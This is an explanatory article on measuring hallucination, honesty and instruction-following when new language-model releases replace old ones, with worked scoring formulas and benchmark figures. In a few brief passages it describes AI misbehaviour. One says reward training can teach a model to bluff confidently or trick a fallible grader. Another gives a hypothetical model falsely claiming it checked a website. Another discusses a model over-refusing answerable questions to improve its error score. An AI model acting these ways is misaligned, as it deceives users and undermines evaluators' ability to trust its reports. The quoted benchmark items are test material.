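# Comparing honesty and error rates across successive AI model releases

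## What is compared when a new model replaces an old one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that build these models replace them often, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is typical. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of changes for programmers, dates GPT-5.4 to March 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 to April 24 and GPT-5.6 to July 9. GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. Each of these is a release, meaning a model, or an update to one, that a developer puts into service under a name.

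A new model may give more or fewer false answers than the old one. It may also answer "I don't know" more often but follow instructions less well. To find out, testers give both models the same tasks and grade the replies. They must first decide exactly what they are testing and what counts as a failure.

### What can change between releases

A new model can differ from the old one in its training data. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage they call pretraining. A model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), pretraining leaves models producing plausible falsehoods about rare, arbitrary facts of this kind. New data changes which of these facts a model has learned and moves the date at which its knowledge stops. OpenAI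 gives that date as April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two dates: the end of the training data, and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For some models the reliable cutoff is five months earlier, so the model may have read something about an event in those months, but probably not much.

After pretraining, developers train the model on preferences and rewards. People or grading programs score the model's replies, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. What earns a high score can differ from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing and safety report published with the release, describes giving the model tasks it could not complete, because the web browser was disabled or a promised image was missing, and rewarding it for admitting this. Rewards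 can also make a model less honest. It may learn to sound sure of itself, or to trick a fallible grader, if doing so has earned high scores. So two releases with similar knowledge can differ in whether they bluff or admit they are stuck when they reach the limits of that knowledge.

Many current models also reason in writing before they reply, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for customers, lists five levels, from "low" to "max". Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Claude Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a customer who has never changed the setting drops a level when switching models. Setting both models to the same level does not fully solve this. Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5.

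The model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions and facts that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic revises the prompts of its Claude apps from time to time, and its *System prompts* says that these revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. This difference can affect factual errors. Simon Willison, who compares the published prompts on his weblog, noticed that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had included text to keep the model from denying that Donald Trump was president. Anthropic dropped that text for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. A tester using the API could therefore have found an error in Opus 4.6 that users of the app never saw.

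Tools are another source of change. A model with web search can look up facts it did not learn in training, and the developer's description of each tool influences when the model uses it. Outsiders see only part of this setup. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. When Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the published text, Claude's reply listed additional blocks for memory, search, citations and files, which depend on which features are enabled in a session.

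The last component is the serving software, which carries requests to the model and replies back. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same for the life of a model ID, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. The request router, the safety classifiers that screen conversations and the logic that picks each word from the model's predictions can all change, and Anthropic concedes that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Some faults have larger effects. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The bug could have affected the results of any image tests run in those three days.

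### Snapshots, aliases and reasoning variants

Each result needs to identify the exact model version tested. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually identified by a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. An alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. Snapshot names and aliases can look alike. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for whichever model ChatGPT is using, and OpenAI moved it on August 6 and again on October 7, 2026. A score recorded under an alias therefore needs a date, because the alias may later point to a different model.

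A reasoning variant is a model set to a particular level of reasoning effort. Testers often list variants as if they were separate models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, has separate entries for GPT-5 at "high" and GPT-5 at "minimal". A single release can have many possible entries. For GPT-5.6, Sebastian Raschka counted three models, six effort levels, two speeds and two working modes, which multiply to 72 configurations.

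Evaluators also have to decide which old model the new one replaces. GPT-5 included a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose between them for each request. In the system card, OpenAI compared the fast model with GPT-4o and the reasoning model with o3, its earlier reasoning model. This pairing is sensible because comparing the new reasoning model with GPT-4o would have mixed the effect of a new release with the effect of reasoning before answering.

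### Four rates from 100 questions

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by saying something like "I don't know". Suppose a model takes a test of 100 such questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 20.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
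| Error rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| Conditional error rate | wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60% |
| Net score | accuracy minus error rate | 50 − 30 = 20 |

The conditional error rate is the least familiar of these. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on the questions it doesn't get right. In the example, the model answers 60% of those questions wrongly and abstains on the rest.

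If the same model guesses on the 20 questions it had left unanswered and gets two right, it has 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones. Its accuracy rises by two points, but its error rate rises to 48%, its conditional error rate rises to 100%, and its net score falls to 4. Measuring only accuracy therefore encourages guessing, an incentive that OpenAI blames for part of the problem. Someone who guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and even that guess is worth making under a scoring rule that counts only correct answers. Under net score, a guess with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. The choice of measure can thus determine which of two models ranks higher.

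Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question gets a net score of zero, and so beats any model that is wrong more often than right. They also use a fourth outcome, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but less detailed than the question asked for. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so a reply of "25" is partially correct. Such a reply doesn't change the net score, but it counts among the questions not answered correctly, so it slightly lowers the conditional error rate.

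Published figures are often labelled "hallucination rate", and readers need to check each time what the tester divided by what. Jackson and colleagues use the term for the conditional error rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses it both for wrong answers as a share of all questions on a short-question test and for the share of factual claims in a reply that contain an error. For the same answers, the model in the first example would have a hallucination rate of 60% by Artificial Analysis's definition and 30% by OpenAI's first definition.

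### Being wrong, being dishonest and not following instructions

Headlines that call a model "less reliable" or "more truthful" tend to merge separate failings. One failing is giving a wrong answer, such as telling a user that a museum closes at five on Sundays when it closes at six.

Suppose instead that the user asks the model to check the museum's website. The search tool fails, and the model replies that it has checked the site and that the museum closes at six. The time happens to be right, but the model has been dishonest because it did not check. A model is honest when what it says matches what it believes or has done. "Believes" is shorthand for something testers have to infer, for example from the answer the same model gives when nothing pushes it towards another. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card similarly defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

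In another case, the user asks for a building's closing time in one short sentence and gets four paragraphs on its history, with the correct time at the end. The reply is accurate and honest, but it doesn't follow the instruction.

A model can be honest and still be wrong. If a museum changed its hours after the training data ended, a model that gives the old closing time without claiming to have looked it up is honestly reporting what it learnt. Better data or a search tool would fix the error, while training for honesty would at most make the model more likely to mention that its information may be out of date.

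The categories overlap, which is one reason people confuse them. The error rate on a factual test includes both honest mistakes and bluffs. In one system card, Anthropic put its tests on factual questions under the heading "Honesty". That makes sense if the aim is to see whether a model admits when it doesn't know, but a reader who sees only the heading may take every wrong answer for a lie. Obedience and honesty can also conflict. If a company's system prompt tells a model to assert something it knows is false, a model that complies has followed its instructions and misled the user. In the system card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counts such compliance against the model's honesty and separately reports results on closed-book factual questions, which the model answers from memory.

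Instruction-following includes both which instructions a model prioritizes and how readily it picks them up. Models receive instructions from several parties, and OpenAI tests whether its models prioritize the system message over messages from the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's messages over the user's. A model that follows instructions more closely may also follow some that its predecessor missed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns customers that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to guidance in the files it can read, and may stop work when that guidance is unclear or contradictory. A customer whose files contain such guidance could mistake the improvement for a fault.

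### Who does the measuring

Developers have the most evidence, because they can test a model before anyone else has it, read its reasoning, and draw on their own users' conversations. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured flattery offline on a fixed set of messages and online on a random sample of replies to real users. But developers also choose which tests to publish, and they have a product to sell. Even a careful system card needs close reading. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures it first published.

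Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run the same tests on models from many developers and don't release models of their own. They mostly see only the API's output, which may come from more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators testing Claude Fable 5 could either send blocked prompts to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or score them as failures. Artificial Analysis accepted Opus 4.8's answers on roughly 8 percent of tasks and published blended scores, which fairly reflect what a customer would get but are a less exact measure of Fable 5 itself.

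Academic researchers contribute tests and statistical methods that others can inspect and reuse. Some also work with developers. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, for example, contributed to OpenAI's work on why models hallucinate. Customers know their own tasks best but have the least knowledge of how a model works internally. A firm that extracts figures from invoices can count how often each release misreads them, which no public test measures, but it cannot easily trace the cause. Anthropic advises customers to try several effort levels on their own tests after a switch, and OpenAI advises those who move from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra to compare the two at the same effort level.

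All of these measures depend on a grader, the person, program or model that marks answers as correct, wrong or dishonest. A simple program can compare a date with a reference date, but free text needs judgement. People are slow and expensive, so testers now commonly use another language model. Jackson and colleagues tried four models and picked a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose marks came closest to those of human graders. Graders can still make mistakes. When OpenAI had people check its grader's verdicts on individual factual claims, they agreed with it 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which suggests that human marking is also an imperfect standard.

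### The order of the work

To compare two releases, a tester first chooses what to count. Short factual questions are the easiest to score because each reply falls into one of a few classes. Long answers and summaries need checking claim by claim, and honesty and instruction-following need tests designed for them. The tester then chooses a reasoning setting, keeps the questions, prompts and grader the same for both releases, and works out whether the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. Before launch, a developer can also try to forecast how often the new model will err in real use, for instance by replaying past conversations with it. Testing continues after launch because a model alias may later point to a different version and the serving software changes.

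## Counting wrong answers to short factual questions

The simplest way to compare how often two releases state falsehoods is to ask both a long list of questions with short, checkable answers, without giving either a search tool or documents. Testers call this a closed-book test. Wrong answers cannot come from a bad web page or a misread file, so the test measures only which facts the model has stored and what it does when it doesn't have the one it needs.

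### Where the questions come from

Wei, Karina and colleagues described OpenAI's 2024 test SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The test has 4,326 questions written by people, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI dropped the questions on which the two disagreed. For most questions, one of OpenAI's models at the time also had to give a wrong answer, so the set leans towards obscure facts. PersonQA is a similar OpenAI test of facts about people.

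Some wrong reference answers and near-duplicate questions remained after these checks. In 2025 researchers at Google removed duplicates and questions with faulty or disputed answers, and published SimpleQA Verified, a selection of 1,000 of the questions with a more even spread of topics. Scores on the two sets are not comparable. SimpleQA is also getting too easy for some models. OpenAI calls it simplistic and reports that some score close to 100%, although small models have scored far lower.

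Jackson and colleagues built the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience with much less human labour. A program running on GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, into questions. It then revised or discarded questions that were vague or depended on a particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

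The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

This way of building a test has its own weaknesses. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the wording may favor models in the GPT-5 family. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025, so newer models probably gain little unfair advantage from having later training data.

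Because the test is deliberately difficult, people who ask a chatbot ordinary questions will see a far lower error rate. The scores are useful for comparing models but are poor predictors of error rates in everyday use. An overall score can also hide differences between fields. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a hospital and a law firm could reasonably have picked different models. The 600 public questions are too few to check the results for each field.

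### Running and grading the test

AA-Omniscience tells the model the topic, asks for just the answer, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Few users include such a statement, so the test measures how readily a model abstains when invited to. A model that bluffs despite the invitation will probably bluff at least as much without it.

A grading model then compares each reply with the reference answer. SimpleQA grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and AA-Omniscience adds "partially correct". Most of the grader's instructions deal with awkward cases. The grader should accept a misspelt name, but a version number must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the reference answer is "1.5.0". In one worked example, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The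 grader must record "not attempted" even though Ginet is right, so a model can guess without risking an "incorrect" grade if it first says it doesn't know.

Some of the grading rulings are hard to reconcile. A reply of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but a reply of 28.1 million counts as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it has more detail than the question asked for. These inconsistencies largely cancel out when the same grader marks two similar models, but they can matter if the new release has a different style, such as usually adding a decimal place.

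Published tables contain errors too. At the launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions it didn't get right. By March 2026, the summary on their results page listed the figure as 0%. The detailed data on the same page has no entry for that model, so the zero probably stands for a missing value.

### A worked example from OpenAI

OpenAI illustrates the problem with accuracy by comparing SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

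| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional error rate | 26 ÷ (26 + 52) = 33% | 75 ÷ (75 + 1) = 99% |
| Net score | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempts 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini and gets two more right and 49 more wrong. In total, it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy would still put o4-mini first and show the new release as a slight regression.

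If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scores 22 − 26*k* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k*. The scores are equal when *k* is 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

SimpleQA came with two other measures that account for abstention. The first is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, which is 22 ÷ 48 = 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24 ÷ 99 = 24% for o4-mini. A model could score 100% on this measure by answering one easy question correctly and skipping the rest. The second measure, the F-score, reduces this problem by averaging that share with accuracy, giving more weight to the lower of the two. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted.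 The F-score is 30% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so the newer model leads by much less than it does on net score.

The F-score still encourages a lot of guessing. Under its formula, one more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, so a model at 30% would gain from any guess with a better than 15% chance. Wei and colleagues also suggested a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues adopted this and set the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer, which gives the net score.

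### Separating knowledge from willingness to guess

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, the conditional error rate (which it labels "hallucination rate") and the net score. Any two of these determine the third. Write *A* for accuracy and *H* for the conditional error rate, both as fractions. The questions that the model doesn't answer correctly make up 1 − *A* of the test, and it gives a wrong answer to a fraction *H* of those. Its error rate is therefore *H*(1 − *A*), and subtracting that from accuracy gives

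net score = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*),

which Artificial Analysis multiplies by 100. For o4-mini this is 0.24 − 0.987 × 0.76 = −0.51. Partially correct answers do not disturb the formula.

The formula helps compare releases because it separates the change in net score due to knowledge from the change due to guessing. For example, Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. The figures that Jackson and colleagues had online in March 2026 convert exactly into numbers of questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 3,354 of the 6,000 questions right and 2,406 wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 240. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3,315 right and 1,339 wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on 1,346.

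The new model gave 39 fewer right answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones, and its net score rose from 16 to 33. Accuracy fell slightly, from 56% to 55%. If *H* had stayed at 91%, that drop would have lowered the score to about 15, so the whole gain came from the model abstaining more often. Accuracy alone does not show this improvement.

Other published figures for the same pair differ slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), written for the February launch, reports that *H* fell from 88% to 50% and that the new model's accuracy was 53%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, published soon after the test came out, gave the older model a net score of 13, three points below the March figure. Both sets of figures support the same conclusion, but comparing the models using scores from different dates could create or hide a change of a few points.

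Releases from different developers can also be compared, as with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in the same month. In April 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but ranked third on net score, with 20 points against 26 for Opus 4.7. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives conditional error rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Opus 4.7. It lists the 86% under GPT-5.5's "high" effort setting, while the 57% accuracy is for "xhigh". Both figures appear to be for "xhigh", because putting them into the formula gives 0.57 − 0.855 × 0.43 = 0.20, the published net score at that setting.

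Rearranging the formula also gives the accuracy of Opus 4.7, which was not among the top three on that measure. Its *H* is 0.36 and its net score is 0.26, so *A* must be about 0.46.

| Release | Accuracy | Error rate | Conditional error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |

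Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered about 11 more correctly than Opus 4.7 and about 17 more incorrectly. Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra errors depends on how the answers will be used. A quiz team might accept the errors, but a pharmacist, who can look things up and has to know when to do so, probably would not.

### Reading high and low conditional error rates

A model can have a low *H* and still answer few questions correctly, or a high *H* and still be useful. In the March 2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on had an accuracy of 54% and an *H* of 92%, and it almost never declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 17% and an *H* of 26%. Despite its higher *H*, Flash had a net score of 12 to Haiku's −4, because it answered three times as many questions correctly.

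Flash answered 3,240 questions correctly and 2,546 incorrectly, while Haiku answered 1,046 correctly and 1,299 incorrectly. If a wrong answer loses *k* times as many points as a right one gains, Haiku scores higher than Flash once *k* exceeds roughly 1.8. Net score sets *k* to 1, which is a reasonable default but still a choice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems with search tools, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a tool.

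The conditional error rate can also mislead anyone comparing successive releases because it can rise when a model improves. The model in the earlier example had 50 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, giving an *H* of 60%. Suppose its successor has learned the answers to 15 of the questions on which the old model abstained and is otherwise identical. It now has 65 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 5 abstentions. Its net score rises from 20 to 35, but its *H* also rises, to 30 ÷ 35 = 86%, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by a smaller total of wrong answers and abstentions. A rise in *H* is a bad sign only if the plain error rate has risen too.

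### Where the latest releases stand

Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and leaving 3,000, so scores from before and after the change cannot be ranked together. In the last results found from the old version, from early September, Jackson and colleagues ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

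Astra had stored fewer of the answers than Fable 5.1 but made up for it in its score by guessing less. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 67%, which by the formula means an *H* of around 73%. Astra was not among the top three for accuracy, so it got no more than 65% right, and its *H* cannot have been much above 60%.

The new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at the start of November. The page's text lists only the top three on each measure, but the formula gives estimates or limits for most of the missing values. This table marks those values "about", "at most" or "below".

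| Release and effort setting | Accuracy | Conditional error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | below 60% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

Both Claude entries can include another model's answers to blocked prompts, as Fable 5's scores did. Astra is not in the top three on any measure in the new version, so its net score there is also at most 46.

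Fable 5.1 currently combines high accuracy with a high *H*. It answers more questions correctly than any rival, but it gives wrong answers to about two-thirds of the rest, so its error rate is about 22%. Carbon's error rate is less than 5%, although it gets about nine fewer questions in every 100 right. Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it leaves at least half the test unanswered or only partly answered. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis announced in mid-November.

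### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue in a 2025 paper, which OpenAI summarises in its account of why models hallucinate, that abstaining can't beat guessing when a test counts only correct answers. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing also does at least as well on an average over dozens of such tests, because it does at least as well on each one.

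Kalai and his co-authors argue that developers build models that guess because they want to do well on leaderboards and system cards, most of which feature accuracy. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much when hundreds of others still reward lucky guesses. They want the main tests to penalise confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. Some school examinations already take marks off for wrong answers.

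The arithmetic proves that a model built purely to maximise accuracy gains nothing by abstaining, but not that actual models guess for this reason, or how much of their error rate a change in scoring would remove. The evidence is mixed. o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of SimpleQA, behaves as the argument predicts. But in November 2025, when developers were all competing on much the same leaderboards, Jackson and colleagues measured an *H* of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Scoring can't fully explain a gap that wide, so training choices inside each company must matter too.

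Kalai and his co-authors also reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because any model can abstain, even though none will ever be able to answer everything. They add that a small model's limits may be easier for it to detect than a larger model's. For example, a model with no Māori can decline any question in that language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence in each answer. The AA-Omniscience results are consistent with this. Among models whose size is public, the larger ones tend to be more accurate but do not consistently have a lower *H*.

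At least one prominent scoreboard has moved in the direction the paper recommends. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an overall ranking that combines several tests, did not include AA-Omniscience in November 2025 but did by February 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the index, and 1 − *H*, which rewards a low *H*, makes up another 5%.

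*H* has half the weight of accuracy in the index, but it deters guessing more than that suggests. Suppose a model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong and 25 abstentions had guessed on one of the questions it skipped. If the guess is right, accuracy rises by a point, adding 0.10 to the index, but *H* also rises from 50% to 51%, subtracting 0.05. If the guess is wrong, *H* rises to 52% and the index falls by 0.10. The guess is therefore worth making only if it has about a two in three chance of being right. Under net score the threshold would be one in two, and under accuracy alone there would be none. Google halved the *H* of its leading model in the same months that the test entered the index. The timing fits the incentive argument but doesn't show that the incentive caused the change.

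### Refusing too much

A developer can also lower a model's error rate by making it refuse questions it could have answered. A model that abstained on every question would be useless, but it would have an *H* of zero and would have ranked fourth by net score among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

No model in the first round came close to declining every question. The most reticent one attempted 42% of them, and the next attempted 65%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, may have come close later. In September 2026 it had the lowest *H* on the old version of the test, at 1%. Models of that size in the March figures got about 7% of the questions right at best. If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it reached the top of the *H* ranking by declining to answer nearly every question.

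A comparison of two successive releases should start with the change in accuracy. If the new model abstains more often and its accuracy stays about the same, the abstentions have mostly replaced wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave 39 fewer right answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones than its predecessor. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the new model is declining questions it could answer correctly. The check isn't conclusive, because a new model can correctly answer some questions its predecessor couldn't while declining others it could get right, leaving accuracy unchanged. Asking the model for its best guess on the questions it skipped would help distinguish these cases.

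Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version of the score. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the score on average when the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). Halving the penalty lowers this threshold from one half to one third, so a model could attempt more questions without reducing its expected score. A model that never answers would still score zero, but more of the models that try to answer would beat it. With the lower penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA score would rise from −4 to 9, while o4-mini's would still be negative, at −13.5.

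No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Someone brainstorming for a pub quiz loses little from a wrong answer, but a clerk who copies a wrong dosage into a patient's record could do serious harm. If testers publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions instead of only a net score, readers can apply their own penalty.

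## Counting errors in long answers and in summaries of documents

Someone who asks how to appeal against a parking fine may get a four-paragraph answer containing twenty factual claims, two of them wrong. Marking the whole answer "correct" or "incorrect" would hide how many claims were wrong, so testers split long answers into separate claims and check each one.

### Grading a long answer claim by claim

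OpenAI graded GPT-5 this way, using its own o3 model, on prompts from two public tests. LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about particular things, such as people or places, or about broad concepts. FActScore has prompts for biographies of notable people. One instance of o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the prompt. Another instance received the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

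The error rate depends on how the grader splits an answer into claims. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics. A grader could count four claims: the place, the year, the number of prizes and the subject. Only the last is wrong, because one prize was for chemistry, so the error rate is 25%. A grader that treated the sentence as a single claim would put it at 100%. Error rates per claim are therefore comparable only if the same grader split the answers, following the same instructions.

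Using o3 to grade its own answers could also bias the results in its favor, if models tend to mark their own mistakes as correct. But o3 still did far worse than GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model that replaced it.

Once the grader has marked the claims, there are two common ways to summarize the results. The claim-level rate is the number of wrong claims divided by the number of claims checked. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error.

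### How claim errors add up

If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, an answer with *n* claims has a probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing no errors. The answer-level rate is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose an old release makes 10 claims per answer and its wordier replacement makes 30, and 1% of each model's claims are wrong. The claim-level error rate is the same for both, but the share of answers containing at least one error rises from about 10% to 26%. The new model also gives users three times as many correct facts per answer, which neither rate shows.

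The same formula rewards brevity. A release that cut its answers to five claims would halve its answer-level rate without becoming any more accurate.

Real errors are not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get nearly every claim in a biography wrong. If each answer contains 10 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, the share of answers with at least one error could be as low as 1%, if every claim in those answers is wrong, or as high as 10%, if no answer has more than one error.

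### From GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's main series of long-answer results comes from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looks for errors in the replies. The claim-level rate counts minor and major errors, but the answer-level rate counts only major ones.

The first results come from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025. GPT-4o, the predecessor of the fast GPT-5 model, dates from 2024.

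| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 (fast model) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Both new models had lower error rates than their predecessors, and the reasoning model improved much more. Its claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and its answer-level error rate was 78% lower.

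The last row helps show whether a model made fewer errors because its answers contained less information. GPT-5's fast model gave 13% fewer correct facts per answer than GPT-4o, so part of the fall in its answer-level error rate probably comes from shorter or less detailed answers. Brevity can't explain the whole fall, because the share of wrong claims also fell.

In the table, o3's correct and wrong claims add up to about 8.8 per answer. If its errors were independent, as the simple formula assumes, about 70% of its answers would contain at least one. The published figure is 22%, partly because it leaves out minor errors and probably also because errors cluster.

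### GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI reported the next results in December 2025 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2. An article by Marina Lyubimova gives the chart's values with browsing on. The values with browsing off come from Mashable's coverage of the card, as quoted by the blogger stephenvantran (2025) in *GPT‑5.2*.

| Release | Wrong claims, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing off |
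|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The last column seems to show the percentage of answers with at least one error, though the quoted text doesn't specify this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), 91.2% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers had no errors with search and 87.3% had none without it. The remaining 8.8% and 12.7% match the figures in the table.

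With browsing on, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor. Its share of wrong claims rose by about a third, and its share of answers with a major error rose by about a fifth. GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote longer answers, averaging 4,222 characters on a health test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), against 2,904 for GPT-5. But extra length alone would have raised only the share of answers with a major error, so it doesn't explain the rise in the share of wrong claims.

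GPT-5.2 Thinking more than reversed the earlier rise in errors. OpenAI described it in the system card as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, and reported in the launch announcement that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. These descriptions are compatible because the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1% in the announcement's figures, which is a relative reduction of 31% but an absolute reduction of only 2.7 percentage points.

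The announcement's 6.1% is slightly higher than the 5.8% reported from the card. The gap is wider without search, at 12.0% versus 10.9%, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's improvement over GPT-5.1 Thinking is either 0.7 or 1.8 points. The announcement's tests used maximum reasoning effort, and a different setting in the card's tests might explain the gap.

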